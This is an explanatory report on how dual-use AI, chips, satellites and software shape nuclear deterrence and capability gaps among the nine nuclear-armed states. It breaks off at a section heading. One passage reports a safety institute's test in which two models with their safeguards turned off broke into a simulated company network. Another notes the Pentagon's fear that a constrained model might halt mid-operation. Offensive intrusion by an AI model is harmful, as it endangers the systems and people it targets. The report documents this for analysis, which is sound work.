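# Dual-use AI and unequal capabilities among nuclear-armed states

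## Nuclear deterrence and the place of AI in it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states can make that threat. From largest arsenal to smallest, they are Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine are both modernizing their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025).

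Much of that AI begins in civilian industry. Companies and armed forces use the same models, chips, satellites and software, and the nine nuclear-armed states possess these very unequally. A November 2026 paper from Perry World House, a global-affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls AI a general-purpose technology, meaning that it has uses almost everywhere, like electricity or the computer. A lead in AI might let one state find another's missiles. Even without that ability, the lead might make the other state fear for its missiles, and that fear alone can change how it builds its weapons and how quickly it is ready to fire them.

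### How the threat of retaliation works

A government considering an attack on a nuclear-armed rival has to weigh what it would gain against the risk of retaliation. If G is the gain, L the loss from retaliation and p the probability of retaliation, attacking is worthwhile only when G is greater than p × L. Nuclear weapons make L enormous, so even a small p can deter an attack. For example, if a government values a conquest at one unit and the loss of its main cities at a thousand, a one per cent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss ten units. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) describes Cold War theories based on this reasoning, in which would-be attackers refrained because they saw that their losses would exceed any conceivable benefit.

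The weak point is p, which an attacker can try to lower by destroying the rival's weapons before the rival can fire them. Strategists use the term counterforce for attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would survive such an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nobody can fix in advance how much damage is unacceptable, because that depends on what the attacker is willing to bear.

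Nuclear deterrence requires enough weapons to survive an attack. States hide them in submarines, move them around on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. The United Kingdom keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook. Someone with authority must also learn of the attack, decide how to respond, and get an order to the surviving crews. States do this through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures they use to control their nuclear weapons and order their use. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can decide to fire, while China may require a collective body to agree.

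The warheads also have to get past any missile defences the attacker has. One common answer is to load several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. But this design also makes the missile a good counterforce weapon. As Kristensen and Korda explain, a single incoming missile of this kind can threaten up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure in a crisis to launch their missiles before they lose them.

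Some states deal with that pressure through launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this. The posture makes it less important that the weapons could survive an attack, but it gives leaders only minutes to decide and forces them to rely on sensor data. France has no such policy, and China and India have traditionally stored warheads apart from their launchers, which leaves more time to find out what has happened. China's practice may be changing. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have deployed up to 34 warheads with operational forces, and China is also developing an early-warning system.

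Strategic stability is a condition in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by building up in peacetime (arms-race stability). Many definitions cover only crisis stability. Both kinds depend on second-strike capabilities. If one state's forces look vulnerable, even if they are not, that state has a reason to strike early in a crisis, and its rival, expecting this, has a reason to strike even earlier. In peacetime, the same perception gives the state a reason to build more weapons, which its rival may then feel obliged to match.

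Nuclear rivals were dissatisfied with mutual deterrence and looking for counterforce advantages long before machine learning. Trinkunas and Lin cite the historian Francis Gavin's observation that the United States has never truly accepted being deterred by other states' nuclear weapons, and that its Cold War plans reflected an ambition to make nuclear war winnable. Kristensen and Korda rank the wish to keep a secure second strike as perhaps the most important reason nuclear-armed states modernize their arsenals.

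Nuclear war could also start without any government deciding that it would gain from a first strike. SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish deliberate escalation, which a state intends, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental escalation, which results from mistaken or unauthorized acts. A conventional air raid that happens to destroy nuclear missiles would be inadvertent escalation, and an attack prompted by a false alarm would be accidental. The inequality G > p × L explains little about either type because it assumes that both governments understand the situation.

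### Dual use and dual-capable

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. A commercial satellite that photographs wheat fields can also photograph missile bases, and a language model that summarizes contracts can also summarize intelligence reports. The term "dual-capable" instead describes an aircraft or missile that can deliver either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China's DF-26 missile, for example, is dual-capable but has no civilian use.

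Dual-capable weapons are common. By Kristensen and Korda's count, China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia field dual-capable missiles, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states fly dual-capable aircraft. Russia has fired one such missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. A state under attack from such a weapon may not know whether the warhead is nuclear. A state that bombs the launchers in a conventional war may also destroy part of its enemy's nuclear deterrent.

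Both problems are examples of entanglement, the sharing of sensors, networks or sites between nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one can hit or appear to threaten the other. Entanglement extends well beyond missiles, and American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Entanglement is the main reason a dual-use technology that an army buys for conventional war can affect nuclear forces.

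### Where AI meets nuclear forces

Public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that decides on its own to launch a nuclear weapon. Governments have found that scenario relatively easy to disavow, as Perry World House observes, but they have not formally committed to renouncing it. By mid-2025, just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use.

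Less is known about what AI already does inside NC3. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI contributes to many such systems. They report the common assumption that it mainly does supporting work, which includes predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces, and that it has no main role in the high-risk uses of launch authority, targeting and crisis advice. This remains an assumption because every nuclear-armed state keeps its NC3 secret. Daryl Kimball sounds less reassured in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), where he describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into nuclear command systems to process more information more quickly. The two accounts are compatible, because software that sorts incoming data affects what the person with launch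 authority sees even though it cannot launch anything itself.

AI can also be built into the vehicle that carries the warhead. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. However, most AI connected to nuclear forces is further from the launch decision, in systems that armed forces use for many other purposes.

The first stage is warning and intelligence, where AI can sift satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages faster than analysts can. Trinkunas and Lin argue that this might help leaders separate useful information from noise, and that surveillance from space might give them more time to think. But the software can fail on data unlike anything in its training, or after an opponent has tampered with the data.

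Some decision-support systems only organize data, while others predict what will happen or recommend a course of action. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as where a ballistic missile will land, can be solved with physics and enough data. AI does much worse with mysteries, such as whether a rival government means to escalate. People may still follow its advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. The usual counter-example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted his equipment and chose not to report what turned out to be a false alarm of a nuclear attack. An officer whose system had a long record of being correct might find it harder to distrust a warning.

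Targeting affects second-strike capabilities most directly. A truck-mounted missile survives because the attacker does not know where it is. Plentiful sensors, AI that searches their output, and accurate conventional weapons could together remove some of that protection. Trinkunas and Lin stress that this could happen without the attacker using a nuclear weapon first.

Conventional strikes on nuclear forces have already happened. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into the country. The attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers (SIPRI 2026, yearbook summary). In the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Neither episode led to nuclear use, and India and Pakistan both took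 deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. This is only somewhat reassuring, because Russia's missiles in silos and submarines were never in danger, so these cases provide little evidence of how a state would behave if it thought it was about to lose its whole deterrent.

Missile defence and counterforce reinforce each other, because a shield that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. Better AI in tracking and interception would add to both. Cyber operations can target command systems instead of weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may only want to win a conventional battle, but the victim may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

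Some of these tools could also steady a crisis. Good cybersecurity protects the links between leaders and their forces, and long-range conventional weapons give a government an alternative to using nuclear ones. The effect of an AI lead also depends on the rival's arsenal. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

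### The nine arsenals in 2026

The arsenals are very unequal. The table gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads in storage that a state could still use, and the total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total inventory |
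|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | nil or negligible | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | nil or negligible | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | nil or negligible | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, and nearly all of those are Russian or American. The world total has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, a decline that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) credits in part to a series of treaties. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. SIPRI's estimate of usable stockpiles, however, rose by roughly 130 over the year, partly because its researchers revised their figures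 for Russia.

China accounts for much of the change in outlook. Its arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, and it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites a 2024 Pentagon assessment that China might have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. This growth has led to talk in Washington of two nuclear "peers". The term overstates China's current position, since the American stockpile is still about six times as large as China's and the Russian stockpile about seven times. Even so, a third large nuclear power makes limits harder to agree on. Two states can accept equal ceilings, but among three, at most one can have as many warheads as its two rivals combined.

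New START, the last treaty built on equal ceilings, ended on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year. The United States did not take up the offer, and President Donald Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) pointed out that the two largest strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Outsiders also lost the official figures that the treaty had produced,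 which is one reason estimates like those in the table are now more uncertain.

A second setback followed on 22 May, when a conference in New York to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Under the treaty, most states forgo nuclear weapons and five recognized nuclear powers commit to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties hold these conferences every five years. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the American delegation insisted on and Iran refused. The dispute had little to do with AI, which negotiators had by then mostly dropped from the text. The first draft had referred to human control over nuclear weapons and to the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces. According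 to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators had removed both references by the fourth revision and kept a milder one to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals. In the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient". He notes that the three governments have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, and that it has yet to produce tangible results on arms control.

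## How civilian AI becomes military capability

Private companies do most AI research, mainly for civilian customers. The early chip industry, by contrast, sold mostly to the American government. Fairchild Semiconductor drew up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the American military and NASA, and could design its products around their needs. A military that wants today's AI usually has to adapt something that a company made for offices and programmers. How far a lead in civilian AI is also a military lead depends on how much work this adaptation takes.

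Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, written at the AI company OpenAI, proposes a conversion rate between civilian AI progress and military capability. If civilian models improve by x per cent and military capability rises by y per cent as a result, the rate is y/x. At a rate near one, civilian progress passes almost fully to the armed forces. If a model became 50 per cent better at reading documents and this made an intelligence staff only 5 per cent more effective, the rate would be 0.1. Nobody has measured the rate, and it is unclear what one per cent of military capability would be, so the ratio is more useful as an idea than as a statistic. Hickey judged it low in 2024, when armed forces had barely begun to use foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks), but that judgement soon became dated.

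Hickey divides the development of such a model into four stages: inputs, capabilities, system use cases and deployment. The stages overlap because developers often keep training a model after its release. The paper mainly examines whether outsiders can tell civilian from military uses, but the stages are also useful for identifying what an army has to add and pay for.

### What an army has to add

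AI models require data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train and run them. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of material, much of it from the internet, to give it general knowledge. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. An army can leave the first step to a company and pay only for the second. In Hickey's example, a model that already recognizes objects in pictures learns from satellite and sensor data to spot important movements of an opponent's missiles. The computing for fine-tuning is cheap compared with that for the initial training, but the army must own or buy the sensors, and it needs analysts with security clearances to label the data. The dataset is small, so mistakes in it matter more, and secrecy limits how many people can look for them.

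A trained general model may need no conversion for some military tasks. Skill in long-term planning is as useful to military commanders as to a company, whereas software that drives a car has few other uses. The main expense at this stage is finding out what the model can do. Developers and academics test civilian abilities publicly, but armed forces test in secret, and Hickey found few evaluations designed for military work.

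A model also has to be part of a system, with data feeds, a user interface, security controls and often hardware. Much of the software is again common to civilian and military systems. A program that plans deliveries for a retailer, for example, is similar to one that plans ammunition supplies. Hardware is more expensive to convert. A model that predicts the path of a medium-range missile may also work for a longer-range one, but it cannot make the interceptor fly any higher. Hardware also limits drones. They cannot wait for responses from a distant data centre and have little room or power for onboard chips, so they tend to run smaller, more specialized models.

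Most of the remaining costs come with deployment. Hickey lists research for specific military applications, tests in military conditions and compatibility with existing defence systems. Staff also have to learn new ways of working. The supplier's terms can limit deployment too, since a company that controls access to its model can refuse certain customers or uses. It loses most of that control if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and ignore the terms.

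### Language models at the Pentagon

The best-documented case of civilian AI entering military use is Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Palantir, a defence software company, hosted the model on secure military networks, where it turned large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an independent agent, and that it was not connected to weapons.

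Paige McNamee of the news site Capital Brief, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that was supplying targets and target priorities for American operations in Iran. An ordinary commercial model had become part of a nuclear-armed state's targeting process little more than a year after the model was cleared.

By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a vendor who restricts lawful uses inserts itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use,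 not operational decisions. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing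 on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

Whatever the courts decide, the dispute is a fair test of how far a supplier's terms can limit military use. Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of the two excluded areas. But within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, and Google and Elon Musk's xAI were also available as suppliers. After a public backlash, OpenAI added limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted. A supplier's terms can therefore influence how the military uses civilian AI, but they are unlikely to prevent that use while competitors sell models of similar quality.

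In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. What such a model could do there depends partly on data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, suggests that AI could automate parts of weapons research where laboratories have accumulated many records, such as simulations of nuclear explosions and studies of how warheads age. Those records are secret, so commercial developers cannot train models on them. The participants considered using AI for such research less risky than using it to advise leaders in a crisis.

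### The same chips in rival laboratories

Chips are even harder than models to classify as civilian or military, because the same processor can serve a bank, a film studio or a weapons designer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, had bought American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, although the United States had put it on an export blacklist in 1997. The academy got the chips, made by companies including Intel and Nvidia, through resellers in China. Many went to a laboratory that studies computational fluid dynamics, which includes modelling nuclear explosions.

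The procurement documents the newspaper used are good evidence that the purchases happened, but weaker evidence that the chips contributed to weapons. Fluid dynamics has many other uses, and a purchase order does not show which calculations the buyer ran. The chips were also of types common in data centres and personal computers, so the restriction applied more to this buyer than to the product. The story was not mainly about AI, since laboratories simulated explosions on conventional supercomputers long before they had language models.

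American weapons laboratories openly buy the kind of processors that the academy obtained through resellers. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has more than 40,000 processors from the chipmaker AMD, which sells closely related ones to commercial AI companies. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States has not tested explosively since 1992. These simulations also require software and data from past tests, which the laboratories in both countries supply themselves. Buying openly makes it easier to build at this scale. Resellers can probably supply enough processors to keep existing programs running, but they are a poor way to assemble tens of thousands of matching ones.

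The newest chips are more useful in the data centres where armed forces process intelligence and design weapons than in the weapons themselves. Hickey points out that equipment in the field needs durability, security and reliability more than speed, and can often use older chips. Because military data centres look much like civilian ones, export controls on chips tend to affect civilian and military users together.

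### One satellite picture, three users

Commercial satellites now photograph much of the Earth daily in fine detail, and some carry sensors that can detect heat from a reactor or a uranium enrichment plant (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025). Too few people are available to examine the images. AI helps by aligning images of the same place from different dates, marking what has changed and identifying objects. These steps are nearly the same whether the user is an agronomist, a treaty inspector or a targeting officer.

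The users train their models on different examples and can tolerate different amounts of delay and error. Someone looking for diseased wheat can accept a false alarm in one field out of twenty. An inspector who sees a suspicious new building has weeks to gather other evidence or ask for an explanation. A targeting officer may have minutes, needs coordinates precise enough for a weapon, and must pass them to a crew that can still reach the target. The combined system of sensors, communications and weapons this requires is expensive and has no civilian equivalent.

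Allison and Herzog report early promise from systems that combine heat sensors with AI, but say that automatic detection of nuclear activity remains difficult because states deliberately disguise it. Wheat fields are not disguised, so a program's accuracy on farmland is a poor guide to its accuracy against camouflage and decoys, which also matters for finding mobile missiles. Using several kinds of sensor at once partly compensates for this because, as Hickey notes, a deceiver would have to fake the signals in all of them. The organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already does this, using machine learning on seismic, acoustic and radioactivity data to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes.

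### Software flaws

Software has the shortest path from civilian to military use. A program that finds security flaws does the same work for a defender as for an attacker. The defender then has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it, while the attacker has to turn the flaw into a working exploit and reach the target undetected. Neither needs special hardware, and much of the code they study is public.

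In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, working unaided, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The result shows that the models are highly skilled, but not how often they would succeed against an alert defender or how much of that skill an ordinary customer could use.

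The Federation of American Scientists lists finding software flaws among the lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear forces, alongside maintenance and treaty verification. That seems right when a state examines its own systems, but a rival cannot easily know that it examines only those. Hickey similarly argues that an intrusion may begin as a defensive way to watch an opponent and later become a means of attack.

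Nuclear command networks are harder targets than company networks. States try to keep them separate from the internet and to keep their designs secret, so an attacker needs access and inside knowledge that a commercial model does not supply. Participants in the Federation's roundtable heard of proposals to include commercial systems in the next generation of American NC3. This could weaken the protection, because outsiders can buy and study any commercial component.

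### Building a bomb in secret, and detecting it

Civilian technology can also help a state without nuclear weapons build one in secret. Allison and Herzog use the term "proliferation-enabling technologies" for tools such as 3D printing, precise machine tools and simulation software, which may reduce the need for conspicuous factories and tests. Language models could add some of the practical knowledge that would otherwise have to come from experienced engineers. Companies don't have to intend this, because their ordinary customers pay for the same general skill in mathematics, coding and science.

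Detection-enhancing technologies, by contrast, help expose secret nuclear programmes. Besides satellites, they include software that searches trade and shipping records for illicit purchases, and remote monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Allison and Herzog expect these technologies to improve in jumps, since governments have tended to pay for better detection after a scare. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991. The enabling technologies improve more steadily because of commercial demand.

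The model represents this contest with two indices. P, a state's ability to evade detection, starts at 20, and D, the world's ability to detect, starts at 50. P grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of nuclear material. D rises by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. With heavy early spending, it instead rises by 12 points in year one and by 10 in each of years three and six. Discovery is almost certain while D is clearly higher than P, but the chance drops to 10 per cent once P is clearly higher.

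Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, which corresponds to ten capable states that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is then

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ 0.05 × [1 − Pr(detection at time t)] dt.

The chance of detection changes quickly when P overtakes D, so R(10) is close to the number of years in which P leads multiplied by 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. If AI improves slowly, P takes the lead after about 6.3 years and holds it for the remaining 3.7, so R(10) is about 3.7 × 0.045, or 0.17. In the last two columns of the table, attempts can become up to four times as frequent because more states try when detection is weak.

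| Pace of AI | Enabling technology doubles every | Ordinary detection | Heavy spending | Ordinary, more states tempted | Heavy, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Heavy spending almost removes the risk in the slow case and halves it in the middle one. In the fast case it does very little, delaying the point at which P overtakes D by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that, at that pace, governments would gain more from controlling the enabling technologies or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

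The model is meant as an aid to thought and should not be read as a forecast. Its starting values are judgements, and its fast case applies a doubling time from general AI progress to the ability to hide a weapons programme. That is a big assumption, since a better AI model does not make an enrichment plant smaller or its electricity use less visible. The point about timing is more robust. If detection improves only after a crisis, it will stay behind concealment for longer, and each year behind is harmful.

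### How easy is conversion?

Hickey argues, mostly on technical grounds, that general models make civilian AI easy to convert to military use, and the Pentagon's experience supports him on the technology. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple. Even so, removing Claude took about seven months from the formal notice in March. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By early October the military had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The removal missed an end-of-August deadline because so many systems contained Claude, according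 to a Korean summary of the same report (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

Getting a model into military systems can take even longer. In December 2025, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million military and civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first, and officials said other companies' models would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing, even though the models were for unclassified work. Michael said that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, so a wait of eight or nine months can leave the military using something well behind what the public has.

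Secure versions may also do less. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that even an excellent model can lose much of its value on a classified or restricted network.

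Staff also need time to adjust when a model is replaced. Kahn warned that people who had learned to check for Claude's typical errors would keep looking for those while its replacement made different ones, and she expected some increase in automation bias during the change. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who doubts that states will easily absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, because earlier ones demanded tacit knowledge and capable institutions. They reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. This is convincing about skills but less so about institutions, and they also complain that promising detection software can sit unused for years while agencies validate it and argue over secrecy.

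A government can choose to skip testing, so safety tests and security reviews slow mainly the states that insist on them, while secret data and special hardware slow every state. The Federation's participants thought that testing of AI for nuclear-related systems already lagged behind its use, and in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy to put AI into use faster. A state with somewhat weaker models could make up part of the difference by deploying them sooner, though it would know less about how they fail.

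## What nuclear-armed states are unequal in

A state can be ahead of its rivals in AI in four ways. It may have more chips, data centres and electricity, better models, better sensors and weapons for those models to improve, or armed forces that put new tools to use sooner. A marked inequality in any of these is a capability asymmetry, and a state can lead in one while trailing in another. Comparisons of the United States and China often fail to distinguish between the four, so the American lead in a single year can be reported as seven times, three months or 2.7 per cent.

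### Chips, data centres and electricity

Compute is the easiest to count, because chips are physical goods that cross borders and draw power. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. The other seven nuclear-armed states share the remaining 18 per cent or so with the rest of the world.

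Other estimates put the American lead over China between five to one and nine to one. An older Epoch AI count of large computing clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the world total and China 15 per cent, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of nine to one. The Chinese figures are less certain, partly because of smuggling. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip used as a common unit), with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all China's compute.

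Cottier and Bye (2026) made one such estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, for a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They identified the cooling units in satellite pictures and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips had filled each building when it opened. They estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

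That was about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would cut Horinger's share to 5.5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* forecasts that another building will open at Horinger in late December, raising its total to 104,000 and its share back to 7 per cent. Comparing the largest sites overstates the gap in capacity between the two countries.

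China has the advantage of plentiful electricity, although Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of power than Nvidia's. The American lead is also vulnerable because it depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026).

A country's share of AI compute also differs from its government's own capacity. Five American companies held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's firms do from what happens on its territory, and warns that neither alone gives the government control. Companies headquartered in Switzerland, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland.

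### Models

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the leading American models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached Kimi's score on a common index. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

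Other methods give longer lags. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts Chinese laboratories six to nine months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open with closed models, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. It finds a lag of 4.4 months. Since the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, the lag can be turned into a difference in ability:

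2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla also finds that the length of tasks open models can handle has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

The figure of 2.7 per cent comes from Stanford's AI Index, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. The percentage gap means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 39-point difference implies that people would prefer the American model's answer in 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 per cent, of comparisons. This is a small lead in user preference, and it is little evidence of how the models compare on long or difficult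 work.

All these comparisons use published models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a government with access to unreleased models could be further ahead than these comparisons show.

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in compute. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, China would need about 20 months to grow its compute sevenfold and reach the current American level, while its models are three to nine months behind.

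### Sensors and weapons

The capabilities that AI improves cannot be measured in a common unit. A program that finds trucks in satellite pictures is of little use to a state without recent pictures, and its findings are of little use without a weapon that can reach the truck. The United States, China and Russia have large fleets of military satellites. North Korea put its first spy satellite into orbit only in November 2023, and the British armed forces, which had long relied on American intelligence, launched their first imaging satellite in August 2024. Russia also makes missiles, submarines and drones in quantity, so it has plenty for AI to improve even though its AI industry is modest.

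Commercial imagery narrows this gap for anyone who can pay. The pictures of Horinger came from Vantor, a commercial supplier, and were sharp enough for Cottier and Bye to see that cooling fans were turning. But the supplier's government can restrict access. In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped Ukraine from using an American government programme to get pictures from the same company, then called Maxar.

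### The nine states compared
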